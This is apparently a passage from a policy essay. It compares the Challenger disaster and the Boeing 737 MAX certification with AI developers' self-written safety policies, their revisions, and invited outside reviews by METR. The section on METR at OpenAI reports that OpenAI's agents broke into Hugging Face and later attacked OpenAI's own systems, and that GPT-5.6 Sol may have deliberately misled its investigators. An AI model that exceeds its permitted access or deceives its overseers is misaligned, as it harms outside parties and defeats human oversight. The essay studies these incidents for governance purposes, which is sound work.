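Some of the engineers involved give a less forgiving account. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. In *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), he describes NASA pressuring Thiokol, whose managers then overrode engineers who had told them plainly that the launch was dangerous. Boisjoly also blamed intimidation by NASA. The presidential commission partly agreed, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

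The dispute is about what the managers believed when they voted. Vaughan's account explains well how erosion became routine and why Mulloy saw the engineers' limit as the new claim that needed defending, but it explains the vote less well. The managers had heard the engineers' unanimous recommendation against launching, they left the engineers out of the vote, and one of them described the change of mind as swapping an engineering hat for a management hat. Still, it is hard to believe that they expected to lose the shuttle. Most likely, years of accepted erosion made it easier for them to discount a warning they had clearly heard.

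The two accounts call for different protections. If managers knowingly override their experts, a company needs ways for those experts to object outside the chain of command. Anthropic has some of these. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, promises them protection from retaliation and gives the board quarterly updates on the reports. But if Vaughan is right, staff won't use such a channel during the most dangerous period, because they won't think anyone is breaking a rule. A company then needs somebody to compare its current practice with its original standard.

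### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a promise "not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In 2023 the company also promised to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling" and to manage its finances so it could afford one.

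Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the stronger ones that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its closest competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it can't yet do the same.

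The company's main reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This concession implies that a strict limit can distort the measurement it depends on, as bonuses for low injury rates did at Texas City.

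Critics thought the change broke a promise. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it will not keep.

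Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it added requirements to publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months and to maintain a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of those goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated method for finding ways around its weapons filters. These are real gains, but Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

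Williams and Freund also show that the old commitment always contained an exception, which grew with each rewrite. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 rivals' conduct had moved from a footnote into the structure of the policy.

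### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made a similar change ten months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, barred the release of any model that still posed a high risk after safeguards. In the revision of 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

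The company reasons that once a rival has made a dangerous ability widely available, restricting the same ability in ChatGPT prevents less harm. Critics doubt that the framework binds OpenAI to anything. Barkett and colleagues cite a study titled *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

NASA could not have used this argument. The danger to *Challenger*'s crew came from one set of seals, and a leaking rocket in another country would not have made those seals safer. The danger from AI partly depends on what other companies release, so a developer that cites its rivals may be reasoning correctly. But every developer can cite the others, and if each one allows itself to move toward the weakest, all their standards may fall even though none of them chose that result. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows that process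 but does not prevent it.

### Standards that developers write for themselves

NASA's engineers could measure how far they had departed from a requirement. They expected no erosion and found 0.053 inch, and an outsider can still compare the two figures. An AI developer writes its own limit, decides what the limit means, judges whether a model has reached it and can then rewrite it. Barkett and colleagues observe that without a mature standard, practices that would otherwise look deviant "simply become the standard". A developer therefore needs no waivers, so there will probably be no trail of them like Mulloy's.

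The contrast is only partial, because NASA also rewrote its limits and disputed their meaning. It replaced a limit of no erosion with one of 0.090 inch. On the evening before the launch, McDonald pointed out that Thiokol had qualified the boosters only down to 40°F, and Mulloy answered that this figure referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which changes slowly. But NASA could not rewrite the condition of the rings that came back from a flight.

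Anthropic's policy once contained limits that definite. In October 2024, according to notes on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four small lapses. One set of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. Another was not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required, a sixfold margin in the scale of training. Anthropic judged that neither lapse created much risk. In the new version of the policy, it lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer.

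This is the closest match to the O-rings in either company's record, because Anthropic departed from a written standard without causing harm and then changed the standard to fit. But the change has a good defense. Anthropic said that the short deadline made teams rush their tests, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the buffer reliably. A rule that damages the work it is meant to protect should change. Anthropic also published its lapses, which makes it much easier for outsiders to object.

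### The test for drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a test in which revisions that reflect learning should follow safety findings, and those that reflect drift should follow competitive events. The table applies this test to the five revisions by the two companies between 2024 and early 2026 that most changed what their policies required. The last column gives the latest major model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic at the time, excluding the company's own.

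| Revision | Direction | Stated reason | Nearest safety finding | Last rival release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 15 October 2024 | Mostly looser: fewer and less prescribed tests, but a new threshold for AI research | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Its review of its own lapses, published the same day | OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September |
| Anthropic, 31 March 2025 | Mixed: a new weapons threshold, but no duty to define the next level's tests early | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Its February warning that its next model might need stronger safeguards | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March |
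| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Looser: may adjust to a rival's release; no longer tracks persuasion | A rival's release can change the risks | Its February warning that its models could soon help novices make known biological weapons | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Looser: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk barely changes | Its finding, announced on 22 May, that Claude Opus 4 might need that standard | OpenAI's o3, 16 April |
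| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | One developer pausing alone could make the world less safe | Its notice of 10 February that a threshold was becoming hard to rule out | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February |

The revision dates do little to separate the explanations, because rivals release models so often. Two of the five revisions came within a week after a rival's release. If rivals release a major model every five weeks, a random date has a one in five chance of falling in such a week, and at least two of five random dates would do so 26 percent of the time. If drift raised the one in five chance to one in two, an analyst would need about 17 revisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Anthropic has made eight revisions in less than three years, counting minor ones, so 17 would take about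 six years.

Safety findings are just as frequent, and the test also counts any finding near a revision as a sign of learning, although a finding can also be a motive for loosening a limit. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had passed a threshold for automating research. Passing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals of their own. Two weeks later the new policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. The company may have learned that the threshold was too subjective to use, or it may have moved a limit it was about to reach.

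A company has reason to relax a limit when it learns that a danger is smaller than expected, and to keep or tighten the limit when it learns that a model is closer to being dangerous. By this standard the companies' record looks worse. Before four of the five revisions, the nearest evidence suggested that models were becoming more dangerous or harder to assess. The exception was the October 2024 revision, when Anthropic's review concerned its own procedures. Of the other four revisions, three mainly loosened what the policy required in future.

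The comparison should also have a column for the companies' own launches. Three of the five revisions came within eight days before the company released a major model, and OpenAI's came the day before. The timing could be innocent, because a company has to apply its policy at launch and notices the problems in it then. But NASA also reviewed the seals just before each flight, when a strict answer would have been most disruptive. Barkett and colleagues test for pressure from rivals, so they would miss pressure from a company's own release date.

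Their strongest evidence for drift, which does not depend on dates, is that provisions for adjusting to competitors have become more entrenched at both companies, as they predicted would happen under normalization. Two companies are too few to show that drift is common in the industry, and a clause that nobody has used is weak evidence that safety has declined. If OpenAI invoked its clause, which it has promised to disclose publicly, that would be better evidence.

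An auditor could restore part of what NASA had by continuing to test against the old limits. Anthropic keeps every earlier version of its policy online, so the auditor could test each new model against both the 2023 version and the current one and publish both results. If an old limit was badly designed, the company could explain why each time, and readers would see how far practice had moved from it. Critics on online forums have already done some of this by hand. They found that Anthropic dropped its duty to define the next level's tests in October 2024, but the changelog did not mention this until March 2025.

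### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's announcement of 10 November 2026 counts clearly against drift, which should make a company slow to admit that it has reached a limit. In an amendment to its stock market filing, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, an outside evaluator had found that Anthropic's development was running about twice as fast as a year before (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

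The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI improves, with AI itself plausibly responsible for much of the change. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic had narrowed this threshold in July 2026. It decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If AI tools tripled the pace while other difficulties cut it to a third, Anthropic's researchers would depend heavily on AI, but the threshold would not be met. The company argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady trend is no sign of that. But the revision leaves out the danger that people may lose track of research that AI systems carry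 out, which doesn't depend on speed.

Anthropic declared a threshold met four months after making it harder to meet, which one would not expect from a drifting company. It also acted on a forecast. The filing concedes that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and waiting for them could delay the decision until after the danger had arrived. If NASA's engineers had treated a cold forecast the same way, they would not have needed a damaged O-ring from a launch at 30°F as evidence of the danger.

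The declaration also had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy. It no longer leads toward a pause, but it does commit the company to log and monitor its critical AI development, work on ambitious security projects and have an outsider review its risk reports. The policy requires that review when a report on a "highly capable" model leaves out important information. But on 9 November Anthropic had said that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold, so it is unclear which model the review requirement covers. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A limit with milder consequences may produce more honest reports, as Anthropic argued in February, but it also restrains the company less.

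### Whether awareness protects them

People at AI developers know this history far better than NASA's staff did in 1986, and some of them think knowing it protects them. Safety research is an established field, the companies employ people to look for failures of this kind, and their leaders discuss the danger openly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked on AI safety since 2016. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing "(or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the company's safety policy, including the threshold it had just narrowed.

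Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk does not remove the structures that produce it, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's later history is close to a test of the claim. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint, and no later shuttle was lost to a failed seal. But it also flew for years with insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle, although its original requirements allowed no such debris. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more people. The board that investigated found many of the causes that Vaughan had described seven years earlier, which suggests that awareness helped NASA prevent another seal failure but did not stop the same process from recurring in another part of the vehicle.

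NASA is only one agency, and many other organizations may have read Vaughan and avoided an accident without anyone hearing about it. The case still suggests watching for definitions that change for sensible reasons during routine work. Staff at an AI company who know the *Challenger* story will probably notice a manager who overrules a unanimous team the night before a launch, but they are less likely to notice this kind of change.

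Safety commentary is also part of some developers' commercial identity, as Barkett and colleagues point out, and a company known for caution may convince its own staff that it is already cautious enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that when Anthropic addressed investors in October, it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

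Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than words. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was about to sell shares to the public, which makes the decision harder to dismiss as marketing. In February the company had withdrawn its commitment to pause, and nothing in its policy had promised a pause on releases. Critics who took the February revision as proof that Anthropic would never stop for safety were wrong, at least about releases. A pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them in its own research.

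The pause is voluntary, though, and the people who imposed it can lift it. Mulloy's launch constraint was also a response to alarming evidence, but it stopped no flights because he could waive it each time. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on releases. The pause would be a stronger safeguard if the company stated in advance what evidence would end it, and if someone other than those two had to confirm that evidence.

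## The Boeing 737 MAX and outside checks on AI developers

A regulator has to certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly passengers in it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames Boeing for faulty assumptions and a lack of openness, and the FAA for "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The findings have become a standard example of the erosion of independent oversight. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

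### What the FAA did not know

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

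MCAS had also misfired on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, the day before the crash. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. Pilots who understood the fault could survive it, so it mattered what Boeing told pilots and the officials who decided on their training.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, but under a program Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. They worked for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict of interest among the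 five main factors the committee identified.

Under the arrangement, the FAA did not learn several facts about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test, although some of the employees acting for the FAA knew of it. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

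Simulator training would have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required it. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the officials who decided on training did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual when Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked them to. A jury later acquitted him of fraud.

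FAA managers also overruled their own engineers. Some specialists feared that debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but the managers accepted Boeing's argument against a redesign. They sided with Boeing again when specialists objected to its removal of some lightning protection from the 787. Neither dispute concerned MCAS. A more independent FAA might have settled the cable dispute differently, but its engineers could not have objected to a simulator result they had never seen.

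The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. One aircraft model can't show how often delegation fails, since the FAA has certified many safe aircraft this way. But there is fairly good evidence that oversight eroded, because the FAA gave up choosing the people who acted on its behalf.

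### Reviewers by invitation

Neither California nor the European Union requires a regulator's approval before a company releases an AI model. In late 2026, the closest outside scrutiny of frontier developers comes from reviewers the companies invite, most prominently METR.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

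OpenAI also excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and the agents' later attack on its systems. All seven questions METR agreed to answer were about the agents and their test, so METR did not examine why OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, the kind of decision accident investigators usually care about most.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone after reading OpenAI's comments. METR also says it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, but it stands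 by its conclusions.

METR depended on one of the systems it was investigating to interpret the evidence, whereas the FAA had depended on Boeing's engineers. METR's reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to read, and they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Their AI analysts missed a large amount of data at one point and invented differences between two sets of transcripts at another. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it.

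METR had much more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR again took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

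METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A reader with only these figures could conclude that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

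METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since faster progress is the danger METR was assessing, but the redactions mean that readers must take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

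METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

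Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, so "not yet" sounded more reassuring than the private report justified. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference between them, and Anthropic, unlike Boeing, had shown its reviewer the less reassuring one.

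### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors. When they release a model, they must also say to what extent outsiders took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had taken part.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to hire an outsider to do it. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluators in most cases. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

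The European Commission can also demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It has had these powers since August 2026. They are the nearest equivalent to the FAA's authority, although the FAA's main check comes before an aircraft enters service.

### Oversight that has not yet had time to erode

The FAA depended on Boeing for expertise and data, and that part of the lesson applies directly to AI. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies. But an outside reviewer also needs the AI developer's permission. The FAA did not need Boeing's permission because it could refuse a certificate until Boeing answered its questions.

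The usual advice after the 737 MAX, to restore the regulator's independence by taking back delegated work and hiring more engineers, assumes a regulator that was once strong. Most of the outside checks on AI developers are still being built, so there is little to restore. Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of their four mechanisms in AI development, but they also describe AI's governance as "embryonic", and an embryonic system has had little time to erode.

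Looking for erosion in oversight could falsely reassure people. METR's access to Anthropic has grown, so an observer who followed only the trend would conclude that oversight was healthy, even though Anthropic could still withhold most of the key evidence from the public and METR had no power to delay a model. Although outsiders can learn more about safety staffing from its trend than from its level, the level matters more for oversight.

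### The case for inviting reviewers

Invited review can be faster than a congressional investigation. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI ten days after the alert that led the company to its own agents, and they published within a month of arriving. The House committee's investigation of the 737 MAX took 18 months and started only after the second crash.

Cooperation can also give outsiders evidence they would not know to ask for. OpenAI supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts. After METR noted in its drafts that there were gaps, OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and gave them a fuller set. The reviewers then corrected the public explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

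Voluntary reviews may also make it harder for other companies to refuse them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

There is some evidence that invited reviewers can remain independent. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then gave METR greater access, and METR criticized the company again in November.

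The main objection is that a company can stop inviting a critic, and METR's admission about its drafting shows that reviewers know this. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite anyone, so favorable reports on companies that do invite reviewers are weak evidence about the rest. Critics on online forums complain that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation after setting restrictive terms, and they want the law to compel access after serious incidents.

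A voluntary precedent can also set a low standard. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation might take weeks or months and require running the models and searching their training data. The inquiry at OpenAI involved six days on site. METR called it an excellent precedent for independent investigation, which is fair for its access to transcripts but less so for its scope.

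Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't send them away. METR has more freedom in one respect, because it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are usually confidential.

### Terms to settle before the next review

Since there is little oversight to restore, the more useful advice is to settle who controls each part of a review before it begins.

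| Question | FAA and the 737 MAX | METR at OpenAI | A stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The FAA, which left much of the detail to Boeing | OpenAI | The reviewer, who can follow evidence beyond the original limits |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers paid the FAA; Boeing paid the employees acting for it | METR's donors, plus free model use from OpenAI | Developers, through a fund they do not control |
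| Who may publish? | The FAA, with most of Boeing's data confidential | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The reviewer, with an unredacted copy for a regulator |
| Who can stop a release? | The FAA | OpenAI | Somebody with no stake in the launch |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to widen the scope when new problems emerge. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. For example, if each reviewer had a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault (an invented figure) and a company privately commissioned three independent reviews, there would be a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one missed it, and the company could publish only that one. Standard terms would require the company to announce each review before it started.

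Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When a company sets the scope for a single reviewer, nobody else can repeat the work. The terms of the review should therefore let a second reviewer see the same evidence.

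It is harder to settle who should pay auditors. METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but this limits how many companies it can study in depth. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. One way would be for every frontier developer to pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire and assign auditors.

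That body would need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. Several of them, including three METR employees, work for organizations that could gain from a larger auditing industry, which is a reason to examine the details. But the US board has been doing this work for more than twenty years.

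Published assessments can still omit some confidential information. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's November assessment was subject to a broader right to redact any non-public information, so outsiders should check which terms govern the next one.

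METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and every redacted review could include one. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending complete reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to see the full version. A regulator or committee with secure access could judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

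Publicity is METR's only means of influencing a release. It may work on a company that is about to sell shares and wants a reputation for caution, but a developer that cares less about its reputation could publish the criticism and launch anyway. As long as no regulator can stop a release, a developer could agree not to launch a model until its outside reviewer has reported on a specified set of tests, though the reviewer would not have a veto.

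The FAA had the power to stop the MAX and did not use it in time, so whoever can stop an AI release must also hear from the people who understand the danger. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and send them up a reporting chain separate from the one under pressure to deliver. An AI regulator should also apply that rule to its own staff, because the FAA specialists who objected to the MAX's rudder cable were overruled within their own agency.
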